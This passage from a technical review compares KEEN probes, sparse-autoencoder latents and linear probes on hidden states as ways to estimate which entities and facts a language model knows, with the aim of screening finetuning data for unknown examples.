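The table shows the Pearson correlation between each score and the model's accuracy on the test subjects. A value of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. The popularity score is the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page.

| Model | Page views | KEEN |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.68 |
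| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.60 |

KEEN also beat probes on the separate outputs of the last attention and MLP steps, which reached 0.49 to 0.63. In another test, KEEN's scores fell as a model declined to answer a larger share of questions.

The comparison with page views probably overstates KEEN's advantage. A few pages get far more views than the rest, so a straight line fits the data badly even when popularity and knowledge rise together. Gottesman and Geva report in a footnote that KEEN still did better when they used a logarithmic scale. The only figure they give is for the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B, where the logarithmic scale raised the correlation for page views from 0.37 to 0.65, compared with 0.66 for KEEN. KEEN's advantage on trivia questions may therefore be much smaller than it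 appears in the table.

Page views are a sensible alternative to a probe because they track how often an entity appears in training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong correlation between how often an entity appears in the OLMo models' open training data and how popular it is on Wikipedia. A filter on page views would catch most unknown facts about obscure subjects but miss many about famous ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted questions for LLaMA-3-8B into three groups by the popularity of their subjects, and the model recalled the right fact in 5% of cases in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular.

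Page views also give an entity the same score under all its names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Pythia 12B's accuracy rises with the frequency of both the entity and the specific written form of its name. A probe applied to the name as written in the training example could pick up this difference between names.

Another baseline is the average log-probability of the tokens in a name, which can be computed from a forward pass without labels. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) uses this as a measure of familiarity and reports an average rank correlation of 0.70 with page views across 22 models. Gottesman and Geva did not compare KEEN with this baseline or with a text embedding like the one Sharma and colleagues use, so some of KEEN's accuracy may reflect only how famous a name is.

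### Choosing a cut-off

A correlation of 0.64 means that the scores account for about 41% of the variation in accuracy (0.64 squared). The squared errors that Gottesman and Geva report correspond to a typical error of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a subject scores 0.3, the model might therefore answer almost none of the questions about it correctly, or it might answer half of them correctly.

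If KEEN's scores and the model's accuracies both followed bell curves, with a correlation of 0.64, the better-known of two random subjects would get the higher score about 72% of the time. A developer who flagged the quarter of subjects with the lowest scores would catch about 56% of the quarter that the model knows least. Flagging by page views, which have a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy, would catch 37%, and flagging at random would catch 25%. To catch 90% of the least-known quarter with KEEN, the developer would have to flag about 60% of all subjects. These figures are only a guide, because real accuracies over five or so questions don't follow a bell curve. But they suggest that KEEN is better suited to deciding which examples to question the model about first than to deciding which ones to delete.

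Part of the error comes from the labels. If a model can answer 40% of all possible questions about a person, its accuracy on five random ones will still vary around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.22, about as large as KEEN's typical error. So KEEN may measure overall knowledge of an entity better than the correlation implies. But this would not help much with screening, which has to predict whether the model can answer the particular question in the training example. Gottesman and Geva acknowledge that one can't tell from a score of 0.55 for Napoleon whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

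### Scores for little-known entities are too high

KEEN's scores tended to be too high for subjects with the lowest true accuracy and were too low for subjects with accuracy near 1. Subjects whose true accuracy was between 0 and 0.5 mostly received scores between 0.1 and 0.5. The scores therefore cover a narrower range than the accuracies, and this held for every model family and size that Gottesman and Geva tested.

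They suggest that the probe may be too simple to capture all of the variation. But training on squared error compresses the scores of any imperfect predictor. If the probe can't tell a well-known subject from a little-known one, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two. For a well-calibrated probe with correlation r, the average score of subjects with true accuracy y is roughly

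mean accuracy + r² × (y − mean accuracy)

Pythia 12B had a mean accuracy of 0.35, and its KEEN probe had a correlation of 0.64. By this formula, the probe would give an average score of 0.21 to subjects on which the model gets every question wrong, and 0.62 to those on which it gets every question right. A more complex probe would widen this range only if it predicted better.

A developer who takes the scores literally and deletes examples below 0.1 would therefore delete almost nothing. The developer can easily fix this by questioning the model about a few hundred more entities, measuring its accuracy at each score, and setting the cut-off accordingly. The overlap is harder to fix, because an entity the model knows nothing about may score 0.3, the same as entities for which the model can answer a third of the questions, and rescaling the scores can't separate them.

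KEEN can rank individual subjects in the wrong order. For 18 subjects that Gottesman and Geva list from a later experiment, LLaMA2 7B's accuracy before finetuning ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, and the KEEN scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.67. The model correctly answered 86% of the questions about *Reds* and 50% of those about *WarGames*, but *Reds* scored 0.48 and *WarGames* 0.59. A cut-off at 0.5 would therefore drop *Reds* and keep *WarGames*, even though the model knows *Reds* better. None of the 18 had an accuracy of zero. A developer would most need to know what share of zero-accuracy entities would score below a given cut-off, but the study doesn't report this.

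### Reading the probe's weights as words

A variant of KEEN is easier to interpret because each of its weights corresponds to a readable token. It converts the hidden states into scores for every token in the vocabulary, much as Geva and colleagues did, and trains the probe on those scores. This variant was as accurate as the original, and a smaller one that used only the 50 most influential tokens reached correlations of 0.48 to 0.64.

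Tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy, while numbers, abbreviations and word fragments lowered it. Gottesman and Geva interpret the meaningful words as signs of clusters of knowledge and the fragments as signs of gaps. But the meaningful words also identify *types* of entity. AC Milan, for example, scored high on "Players", and Pythia 12B answered 75% of the questions about the club, against 35% for the average subject. Some questions about sport are easy to guess, such as which sport somebody plays, so a probe could do well on this test partly by recognising footballers and films, without measuring how much the model knows about a particular one. Correlations within a single type of entity would show how large this effect is.

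### Later probes ask an easier question

The models in the KEEN study date from 2019 to 2023. More recent studies of entity names have mostly tested whether a probe can tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which doesn't require a graded score. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) replaced real names in factual statements with invented ones of similar origin, and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart from the hidden state at the name's last token. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for Pythia models with more than 2 billion parameters. They also checked a sample of the names against Pythia's training data, which is public. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

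The best layers in that study were just before the middle of the model, well below KEEN's. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), which trained a probe for a different task, also found that the last token of the name was most useful around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Gottesman and Geva found that upper layers worked better than the first three but did not test the middle layers. It is also unclear which token position works best. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that averaging over all the tokens of a name helps a model reconstruct the name, but reconstructing a name is a different task from estimating knowledge. Anyone fitting a new probe should compare several layers and positions on development data.

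Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report an AUROC of 1.000 for a linear probe that separates real from invented entities in a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. However, they used only 50 questions of each kind, and some of the invented names, such as "Norlandia", were obvious. The size of the name's input embedding, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the cases. They also separated common from obscure real entities with an AUROC of 0.993, using the output of a single attention head. They therefore call the signal graded, but they compared only groups from opposite ends of the scale, which gives little evidence about how the signal orders the entities in between.

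*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows that a probe can detect that a name is familiar to a model even when the model describes the person incorrectly. Bielik is a family of Polish language models. In all four models studied, which had 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, a linear probe separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Yet under lenient grading, the smallest model described only 6 of 42 famous athletes correctly, and the largest described 33. Brzezinka then trained probes to predict which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. The best probe, on the largest model, reached an AUROC of 0.93. However, with so few names and a free choice of layer, probes trained on shuffled labels can reach 0.70 or more, and one of the real probes scored lower than some of these.

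## Can sparse-autoencoder features mark known and unknown entities without a trained probe?

A linear probe needs examples labelled by questioning the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might reduce that work, because it is a small network that learns without labels to break hidden states down into recurring features. If one of those features responds to unfamiliar names, a developer could read it directly instead of fitting a probe. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) reports such features in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B.

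### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state

An SAE takes a hidden state x and tries to rebuild it from a few parts. An encoder first turns x into a list of values a, and a decoder then turns a back into an approximation of x:

a = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)
x̂ = a · W_dec + b_dec

Each entry of a belongs to one feature, or latent, in a dictionary much larger than the hidden state. One SAE for Gemma 2 9B turns a hidden state of 3,584 numbers into 131,072 latents. JumpReLU sets a latent's value to zero if it is below a threshold the SAE learned for that latent, and leaves values above the threshold unchanged. With a threshold of 2, 1.9 becomes 0 and 2.1 stays 2.1. A latent is active, or fires, when its value is above zero. Each latent has a direction, a vector with as many entries as the hidden state. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results.

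Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, and a single latent would mean little. The penalty reduces this to about 30 of the 131,072 latents on a typical token, and researchers hope that each latent stands for something recognisable.

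One latent can be computed without running the rest of the SAE. Its value is a weighted sum of the hidden state, using the latent's own column of W_enc, plus a constant, with a threshold applied. Apart from the threshold, this is the same calculation as a linear probe, with weights learned from unlabelled text instead of labelled examples. A linear probe could in principle learn the same weights, so a latent can outperform it only by generalising better or needing fewer labels.

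### Choosing a latent that works for players, films, songs and cities

Ferrando and colleagues took about 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata and asked the models for attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none right, and discarded the rest. They recorded which sparse-autoencoder latents fired at the last token of each name in each layer, and used half of the entities to search for the latents that best separated known from unknown.

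They ranked the latents by a separation score. For a latent that marks unknown entities, it is

s = share of unknown entities on which it fires − share of known entities on which it fires

and for a latent that marks known entities, the two shares change places. A latent that fires on 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones has a score of 0.7. If we count only whether it fires, and not how strongly, the AUROC is (1 + s) ÷ 2, or 0.85 in this example.

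A latent might separate known from unknown films but fail on cities, so the researchers ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one. A latent scoring 0.5 on all four types would beat one that scored 0.8 on three and 0.2 on the fourth. They also excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of the tokens in random text, since those are not specific to names.

The scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 of 26, and then levelled off. The latents that worked across all four types were also in the middle layers, and Llama showed the same pattern. The later probes for familiar names also worked best near the middle of the model, whereas KEEN used upper layers.

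In Gemma 2 2B, the chosen known latent fires on "LeBron James" and on the film title "12 Angry Men". The unknown latent fires on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and on "20 Angry Men". It also fires on "Michael Joordan", so a spelling mistake can make a famous person look unfamiliar. Messy training data may cause other errors too, since typing errors in GPT-2's input activate latents for concepts unrelated to the text, according to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026).

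### The discarded entities are the hard ones

Excluding entities with one correct attribute made sense for getting a clear contrast in the study, but it makes the latents look better than they would in a screen, where those entities are part of the data.

Suppose a latent fires on 80% of unknown entities, 10% of known ones, and 45% of those in between, and that the three groups are equally large. Without the middle group, the AUROC is 0.85. If the middle group counts as known, because the model knows something about each entity in it, the latent fires on 27.5% of known entities and the AUROC falls to 0.76. The 45% is invented, but the AUROC will fall in this way for any latent that fires on partly known entities at an intermediate rate.

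The known group is also mixed. Ferrando and colleagues collected six attributes for films: director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast. If a model gets only the director and genre right, the film still counts as known by this definition, yet most training examples about it would be Unknown. Some attributes are also easy to guess, such as the country of a city with a Spanish name. The researchers acknowledge that guesses may have put some entities in the wrong group, but they were aiming for a reasonable contrast rather than perfect labels.

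### A test on new songs

As a check that doesn't depend on these labels, the researchers measured how often each latent fired on the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, the date they give for the end of the models' training data.

| Model | Unknown latent fires | Known latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

In all three models, the unknown latent fired far more often than the known one. But as a filter, the unknown latent would have missed nearly half the songs in the Gemma models and about a quarter in Llama. Some misses may not be errors, because a new song can share its title with an old one.

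A developer could instead flag every name on which the known latent does *not* fire. That would catch 94% of the new songs for Gemma 2 2B, 78% for Gemma 2 9B and about 87% for Llama. But it would also flag familiar names on which the latent doesn't fire. The test contains no familiar songs, so it doesn't measure how common these are. The developer would need labelled names to choose between the two rules, and getting them would require some of the questioning that the SAE was supposed to avoid.

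### Is it familiarity or just predictable wording?

Ferrando and colleagues concluded that the predictability of a name's tokens, such as "James" after "LeBron", doesn't explain the latents. In a large sample of web text, the correlation between a latent's activation and the probability of the token was never above 0.07. If the latents measured only predictability, the log-probability of the name would work as well, without an SAE.

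This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a latent that fires on very few tokens can't correlate strongly with predictability across ordinary text. Gemma 2 2B's known latent fires on 0.6% of tokens. If we treat it as either on or off, its correlation would be only about 0.08 even if those tokens were a full standard deviation more predictable than average. The measured correlation was close to that, at 0.067. The same model's unknown latent had a correlation of zero, so the conclusion holds better there. A comparison restricted to names would be more informative.

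There is also evidence that the models use these directions. When the researchers added the unknown latent's direction to the hidden state at a name, later attention heads attended less to the name. Adding the known latent's direction made them attend more. The known latent raised attention significantly more than all ten random latents used for comparison in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best unknown latent worked much better. The directions also change how often the chat versions of these models decline to answer.

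The link with attention fits Dang and colleagues' finding that models attend less to a person's name as finetuning on unknown facts makes them hallucinate. A direction can be useful for filtering data without affecting recall, but one that does affect recall is less likely to be an artifact of the names in the sample.

### An uncertainty latent before the answer

A latent read at a name gives the same result for every question about that entity, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for latents that respond to the question as a whole. They used Gemma 2B IT, an older chat model with 18 layers, and an SAE for its 13th layer. They read the hidden state after the question, before the model began its answer.

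They kept only questions that the model answered, rightly or wrongly. This removed the basketball players, because the model declined almost all questions about them. For each latent, they computed a t-statistic, which is the difference between its average activation before correct answers and before wrong answers, divided by the standard error of that difference. They again chose the latent whose worst result across entity types was best.

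The chosen latent separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. It reached an F1 score of 0.72 with a cut-off tuned on separate data. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that get flagged). If half of the answers were wrong, flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.67, so 0.72 is a modest result. The latent also activates on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

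It's also unclear whether a screen could use such a latent. A screen is run on a base model, but Gemma 2B IT had already learned to decline some questions. Its uncertainty latent may partly come from that training. The known and unknown latents don't have this problem, because the researchers found them in base models.

### Linear probes usually win

Ferrando and colleagues did not compare their latents with a linear probe on the same hidden states. Studies of other tasks suggest that such a probe would have done at least as well.

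The largest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether an athlete plays basketball. It used the hidden state at the last token of each text, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines used the full hidden state and included logistic regression and four other standard methods.

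SAE probes beat these baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. The researchers also simulated a developer who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When SAE probes were among the options, the developer picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. Newer SAE designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

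Each SliCK label takes 170 generated answers, so the small-sample results matter most for screening. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and found no benefit from SAE probes, on average, at any size. They also found none when classes were unbalanced or when they randomly flipped up to half of the labels.

However, their SAE probes had to choose latents from thousands of candidates for each new task, which is hard to do well with only a few examples. A developer working with Gemma 2 2B could reuse the unknown-entity latent that Ferrando and colleagues have already found, and would need labels only to check it. The small-sample experiments don't cover that case, where an SAE would save the most labelling.

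SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the texts were translated into French, because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. A latent for unfamiliar names chosen using English questions would need a separate check in other languages.

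Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, reached a similar result on a single task, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents fit it but did worse than the linear probe on the new kinds of prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

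They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original hidden state. Its AUROC on the new prompts was 0.04 to 0.05 lower, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. SAEs may miss many features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test where those features were known in advance.

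Entity familiarity could still be one of the better cases for SAEs. Smith and colleagues note that SAE probes in the 113-task study did better on simple tasks where one latent closely matched the concept. The latents for known and unknown names may closely match entity familiarity, but they are less likely to match whether the model can produce one particular answer, which is what a screen needs to detect.

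### HalluSAE, a result in favour of SAEs

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, report that SAE latents detect hallucinated answers much better than a linear probe. They first compared latent activations for hallucinated and factual answers at every layer of Gemma 2 9B. The difference stays near zero up to layer 22 and then climbs to a peak at layer 35, so they chose the layers of the climb, 23 to 35. Within those layers, they scored each latent by how strongly it favours the wrong answer over the correct one:

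C = a × d · (u_wrong − u_correct)

Here a is the latent's value, d is its direction, and u is the vector that the model uses to score a token as the next word. They kept the 100 highest-scoring latents and trained a logistic regression on them, using 1,260 labelled answers from the HaluEval dataset. They then applied the regression without retraining to 4,000 answers from TriviaQA. The table gives AUROC.

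| Method | Input | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (linear probe) | Hidden state of layer 35 | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| HaloScope (small neural network) | Hidden states of six layers | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| HalluSAE | 100 latents from 13 layers | 0.929 | 0.804 |

The gap between HalluSAE and the linear probe is large, but HalluSAE uses activations from 13 layers and the probe uses only one. HaloScope, which uses the full hidden states of six layers, comes within 0.015 of HalluSAE on TriviaQA. A linear probe on the hidden states of all 13 layers would show how much the SAE itself contributes.

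HalluSAE also gets more information in training, because its selection step uses the identity of the right and the wrong answer, while a linear probe is trained only on whether an answer was wrong. The selection matters a great deal, since latents picked at random from the same layers reached only 0.71 to 0.76 on HaluEval. Small differences between methods deserve little weight because the reported figures are not fully consistent. The AUROC on TriviaQA is 0.80 in the main results and 0.84 in an appendix, and the HaluEval test set is listed with both 270 and 360 answers.

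Even if the result holds, HalluSAE doesn't avoid labelling, since it needs over a thousand labelled answers. Chen and colleagues report that it uses 2.3 times as much compute as an ordinary forward pass, compared with 1.3 times for the linear probe.

### What an SAE could add to a screen

The main advantage of latents is that people can inspect them. In the 113-task study, one latent distinguished human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82. Inspection showed that it fired mostly on punctuation, and the AI texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. Smith and colleagues also inspected latents and found that only the harmless prompts in their data contained questions. A similar check on a screening probe could reveal that it had learned to recognise footballers, for example, instead of familiar names.

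But inspection doesn't require an SAE probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found the punctuation problem again by running an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens and checking where it scored highest. Smith and colleagues point out that a developer can also inspect a dataset with a different model's SAE, because such flaws are in the data. The same reasoning doesn't apply to finding Unknown examples, because whether an example is Unknown depends on what the particular model has learned.

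Latents may be more useful when labels are systematically wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models re-judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of sentences that people labelled as grammatical or not. The models' majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the new judgments considerably more often than a linear probe trained on the original labels. The latent's weights came from unlabelled text, so it had not learned the labellers' mistakes as the probe had. Labels for Unknown examples also contain systematic errors, such as when an exact match rejects correct answers because of their wording. None of these studies tested whether a latent would help there.

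Another possible advantage is that a developer can run the unknown latent over a long response without first finding the names, because the selection process excluded latents that fire often on random text. In web text, the unknown latent fires on 0.5% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, 0.9% in Gemma 2 9B and 2.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. At those rates, a 300-token response would contain an average of 1.5, 2.7 or 7.8 flagged tokens, respectively. With Llama, deleting every response that contains a flagged token could remove most of a dataset, so a developer would have to cut individual claims or set a higher threshold.

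Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are better at discovering concepts nobody was looking for than at acting on concepts already chosen. Screening is the second kind of task, because the developer knows in advance what to detect and can get labels for it.

The decision then depends mostly on whether an SAE for the model already exists. Public collections cover Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, so developers using these models can test a published latent on a few hundred labelled names with little effort. For a new base model, the developer would have to train an SAE first, which Smith and colleagues describe as a major up-front cost. The same labelled names would be enough to start fitting a linear probe, which doesn't require an SAE.

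## Can activations show whether the model knows one particular fact?

A model may know a lot about Napoleon and still not know which military academy he attended. KEEN and the entity latents give his name a single score, so a screen based on them would keep every training example about him, including those whose answers the model can't produce. Such gaps are common even for famous people. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, LLaMA-3-8B failed about half of the questions about the most popular subjects.

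Screening for single facts requires a measurement of the activations that changes with the question. Researchers have taken such measurements either at the end of the question, before the model answers, or after the model has processed the question together with an answer.

### Reading the question alone

Kadavath and colleagues introduced the first kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They gave a language model an extra output, read at the question's last token, and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They also tried training the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains on new kinds of question in early experiments.

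*FactCheckmate* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) trained a small neural network on the hidden states of an unchanged language model to predict whether the model will answer a question wrongly. The network's input is the average hidden state over all the question's tokens, usually from a middle layer. Each label came from comparing one answer from the model with the correct answer by exact match. The model had answered half of the training questions correctly and half wrongly, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. A second version of the network also took the model's answer as input. The table gives the range of test accuracy over five or six models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

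| Questions | Question only | Question and the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (Wikipedia facts) | 70.0–76.7% | 78.2–81.6% |
| MMLU (science exams) | 66.3–71.5% | 78.1–84.0% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 70.4–73.0% | 67.5–77.5% |

A filter with 75% accuracy would be wasteful. Suppose a fifth of the examples are unknown, as in Becker and colleagues' claims from OASST1, and the classifier is right 75% of the time for both known and unknown examples. It would correctly flag 15% of the dataset and wrongly flag 20%, so more than half of the deleted examples would be ones the model knew.

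It is also unclear how much of this accuracy comes from the particular fact in the question. Removing the last three tokens from NQ-Open questions lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.6 to 7.3 points, depending on the model, so some of the signal may come from the subject or the topic. Alnuhait and colleagues argue that the classifier isn't just detecting hard questions, because a version trained on the average of Llama 2 7B's word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached only 52.3% on MedMCQA. But that average is a poor summary of a question, and a better one might predict difficulty well.

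Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, included that stronger control. Their probe is about as simple as a linear probe can be. They ran each question through the model, saved the hidden state h at its last token, and recorded whether the model's greedy answer was correct. The probe's direction w is the difference between the average hidden state before correct answers and the average before wrong ones:

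w = μ_correct − μ_wrong
score = (h − μ) · w ÷ ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The control, which works like PEEK, was a logistic regression trained on the same labels, using an embedding of the question from an OpenAI model as input. The table shows the AUROC on unseen questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset.

| Model | Text embedding | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
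| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.759 | 0.826 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.807 | 0.758 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.790 | 0.735 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.789 | 0.734 |

The text embedding did better than the hidden states for five of the six models, by about 0.05 in each case. The order largely reverses on other kinds of factual question, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take as evidence that the hidden states contain information the text doesn't. But a developer who labels a random sample of a dataset to screen the rest is working with the same kinds of question, where the embedding did better. The comparison somewhat favors the embedding, because the researchers fitted a full logistic regression to it but used only a difference of averages for the hidden states. They chose the simpler method to test whether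 a single direction separates right from wrong answers, not to get the highest accuracy.

The probe needs few labels: about 160 questions gave a robust direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540. If the same holds for SliCK labels, a probe would start to save compute on datasets of about 2,600 trivia questions, roughly half the size estimated earlier, which assumed 5,000 labels. A linear probe also seems to be enough for this task. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that small neural networks predicted success little or no better than linear probes when models answered normally. The networks did better in one test with long reasoning (0.76 against 0.64 for GPT-OSS-20B), but recalling a fact directly doesn't involve such reasoning.

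Some of the AUROC in the table may come from detecting refusals. Several models sometimes replied "I don't know", which counted as a wrong answer, and those questions had the lowest scores. A base model rarely declines to answer, so a screen would have fewer of these easy cases.

The most extreme scores suggest that the probe's output still depends partly on how famous a person is. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral answered correctly, its probe scored those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein highest. The actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest scores even though the model knew his birth year, while A. A. Milne had one of the highest even though the model gave 1892 instead of 1882. The researchers note that many high-scoring errors were off by only a few years, so the probe may be detecting partial knowledge.

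A better test would compare different questions about the same person. If a probe ranked the facts about Napoleon that the model knows above those it doesn't, fame could not explain the result. The main results in these studies pool questions about different subjects, so they don't show how well a probe separates known from unknown facts about a single subject.

A probe that uses only the question also ignores the answer in the training data. It predicts whether the model will answer correctly, but if the training answer is wrong, or is one of several right ones, the model may never produce it even though the probe's score is high. A request for a biography has no single right answer, so a developer would first have to turn each claim in the response into a question, which is one of the steps in Recall Rewrite that a probe was supposed to replace.

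### Reading the question together with an answer

An answer-reading probe avoids this by using the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and the answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested one to find out whether language models contain facts that they don't express, which the paper calls hidden knowledge. The test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

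For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 random ones, and had another language model judge which were correct. If the correct answer from the dataset was not among them, they added it. They then measured how well a score S separates right from wrong answers to the *same* question:

K = pairs with S(right answer) > S(wrong answer) ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K is similar to an AUROC for a single question. The researchers computed K for a linear probe and for three scores based on the model's output probabilities. The first was the probability of the answer, P(a | q), which gives the same ranking as the target loss. The second was this probability adjusted for length. The third, P(True), was the probability of "True" from the shortcut that the SliCK researchers had tried.

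One example shows how much these scores can differ. Gemma had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | P(a \| q) | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
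| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs. P(a | q) ranks three of these pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. Over the whole dataset, the probe had a higher average K than any other score for every model and every type of question. Its average relative lead over the best other score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

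The example also shows why a high K doesn't guarantee a good screen. The probe ranked "Volvo" above every wrong answer but scored it only 0.08. A training example contains only one answer, so a screen has to judge whether that answer's score is high enough. This requires scores that are comparable across questions, which K doesn't measure. A developer could instead compare the training answer with a few wrong answers of the same type, perhaps taken from other examples in the dataset, though nobody in these studies tried this. Each wrong answer would require another short forward pass.

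The probe's training data raises another doubt. The researchers used 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly, with its greedy answer as the correct example and an answer sampled at temperature 2 as the wrong one. Such a high temperature produces odd answers, so the probe may have learned partly to prefer ordinary-looking ones. This preference can't fully explain the probe's results, because the test answers were sampled at a lower temperature and the probe still beat the probability scores. But it could raise the probe's scores for the real names that the researchers added by hand.

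### Errors that look like knowledge

Both kinds of probe assume that a model's hidden states look different when it doesn't know something. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* shows that this holds for only some errors. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may give Portland as her birthplace because it has to name some city. The same model may wrongly give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because his name often appears near "Chicago" in the training data. It produces this second error in much the same way as a correct answer, by drawing on what it has stored about the name.

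To tell the two apart, the researchers blocked the attention from later tokens to the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as an *associated* hallucination if blocking changed the probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers, and as *unassociated* otherwise. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 12,293 answers about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated hallucinations and 7,381 were unassociated hallucinations.

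They then trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type and tested them on 200 of each. They did the same for two scores that don't use hidden states: the probability the model gave to its own answer and the page views of the person's Wikipedia article. The table gives AUROC.

| Input | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
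| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

An appendix gives different figures for two of the Mistral rows, including 0.89 instead of 0.81 for unassociated errors at the name. In both sets of figures, every method detects most of the unassociated errors, but none reliably detects the associated ones. With a mixture of both types, the probes on LLaMA reached about 0.8.

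The numbers for associated errors are low partly because of how the researchers defined these errors. They counted an error as associated if it depended on the name more than a typical correct answer does, which built in some resemblance to correct answers. This explains the attention row better than it explains the hidden state at the name, which also looks very similar even though the model computes it before reaching the rest of the prompt. Fame may be one reason for that similarity, since associated errors made up 29% of all errors for the most popular people but only about 1% for the least popular. Fame also partly explains the probes' success with unassociated errors, since page views alone reached 0.87 for LLaMA.

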